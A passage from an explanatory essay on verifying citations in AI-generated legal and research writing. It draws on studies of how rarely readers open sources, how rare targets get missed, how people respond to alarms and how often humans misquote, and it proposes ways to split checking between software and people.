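This failure resembles the one in *Del Biaggio*, where the paralegal thought the lawyer had done the checking. A better judge model would not have prevented either failure. Software could help by printing the status of each check beside each citation, including "not checked", the category İlter used to keep failed searches separate from missing sources. A lawyer who saw "existence: not checked" beside seven cases would have had less reason to assume the tool had checked that they existed.

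### How often readers open a source

Kirschenfeld knew of no study of how lawyers use citators, so the best evidence comes from studies of other readers, few of whom open sources. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2020) found that readers clicked a reference about once in every 300 page views. The Pew Research Center (2025) tracked American adults' web browsing and reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results* that they clicked a link in the AI summary in about 1% of visits to pages with a summary.

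Most of these readers had little at stake, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a lawyer opens a cited case. They are still evidence that a public chatbot can show bad citations to many people before anyone notices.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations, some relevant and some random. People trusted the answers more when there were citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less, but participants chose whether to check, so they may have done so because they already doubted the answer.

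### Rare errors and frequent false alarms

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

Some of those misses were accidental responses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that most of the effect disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Reading a case is also more deliberate than glancing at an image, so we can't assume the 30% applies to lawyers. But a good checker does make errors rare in the citations it passes. In the earlier example of a judge with 90% accuracy, only five of the 860 passed citations were bad, so a reviewer could read 170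 good ones before finding a bad one.

Airports counter this by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the images that screeners see. A law firm or AI developer could likewise plant known bad citations among those it gives to reviewers, and remove them afterwards. Reviewers would then see errors more often, and the firm or developer would learn how many they catch. If they found 16 of 20 planted errors, their detection rate would be about 80%. That rate is needed to interpret an audit that finds no errors. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because nearly everyone will catch a citation to a court that doesn't exist.

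Flagged citations create the opposite problem, because most of the warnings may be false. *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) describes a laboratory study in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most people responded to about the same percentage of alarms as were true.

This could undo much of a checker's work. The judge in the example flagged 140 citations, of which 45 were bad. A reviewer who followed up a random third of the flagged citations would find only 15 of the bad ones. The other 30 would stay in the document along with the five the judge missed, so a checker with 90% recall would have removed only 30% of the errors. Real reviewers wouldn't choose at random, and a warning that quotes the conflicting passage takes less time to check than a red mark alone. Even so, a developer who raises recall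 by accepting many more false alarms may end up with more errors in the finished document.

### How often people misquote their sources

Human authors' own citation errors make checks by people look even less reassuring. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined 28 studies of "quotation errors", which are statements that the cited source doesn't properly support, whether or not they use quotation marks. It estimated that about 25% of citations had an error and about 12% had a major one. Jergas and Baethge's 2025 update, which included more studies, lowered the total to about 17%, of which roughly half were major.

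Research agents don't look much worse than this on some tests. The *DeepResearch Bench* systems described earlier had unsupported rates of 6% to 22%. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in Onweller and colleagues' stricter test, failed on 23%. The comparison is loose because the medical studies relied on human readers and the AI tests on judge models. Each study or test also used its own definition of an error. Medical authors were also citing papers in their own field, which ought to be easier than writing about any subject a user chooses.

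Lawyers and judges also make citation errors. The errors Sager found in published court opinions in the 1970s come to about 7% of the citations, although that study mostly concerned citation details and case histories rather than whether the sources supported the claims. A careful person is therefore a better final check than a model only if that person opens the source. Someone who merely looks over a polished draft, as Farris's lawyer seems to have done for six hours, may add very little.

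### Dividing the work

Hicks matches each kind of mistake with a way to catch it. A lookup catches a fake citation, a careful reading catches a misstated case, and a citator catches bad law. Catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client. The table extends these pairings using tests of each check.

| Check | Work for software | Work for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Look up every citation and compare the name, court and year | Investigate the citations it can't find |
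| Quotation | Search the source for the exact words | Judge any differences, and see whether the words come from a dissent |
| Support | Flag likely mismatches and show the relevant passage | Read the passage in context and decide |
| Standing | List later documents, with the likely harmful ones first | Read each negative entry on the point cited, and look for new statutes |
| Missing authority | Suggest relevant cases that the draft leaves out | Decide which ones the argument has to address |

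The last row matters because a citation checker examines only what is on the page. Hicks describes tests of AI-written briefs in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief could have these faults even if every citation in it were sound.

Lawyers can't skip cases in a court filing, but they can choose which to read first and most closely. Someone checking a long AI report may have to leave some sources unopened. Which ones they open should depend on how much harm an error would do as well as how likely it is. Suppose reading a source takes 15 minutes. One citation carries the main argument and has a 1% chance of being wrong, but an error would take 40 hours to fix. A background citation has a 10% chance of being wrong, and an error would take an hour to fix. The expected losses are 24 minutes and six minutes,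 so only the first source is worth reading, even though the second citation is ten times as likely to be wrong.

Reviewers should therefore start by reading in full any source that is the only support for an important conclusion. If that source is a case, they should also read the later opinions that treat it negatively. Next, they should check quotations that fit the argument suspiciously well. The judges in *Del Biaggio* thought the lawyer should have been alarmed when AI supplied quotations stating exactly the proposition he wanted, since he had researched the same issue in the trial court without finding them.

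A person should also check claims that combine several sources, or that say a document doesn't mention something, because judge models are often given only one passage. For older cases that interpret a statute, the reader should check the statute's current text as well as the citator's flag, because citators can take years to flag a case that a legislature has overridden.

A reader with an hour left should open a random few of the remaining citations instead of the first few. If one is bad, the reader should check more before relying on the document.
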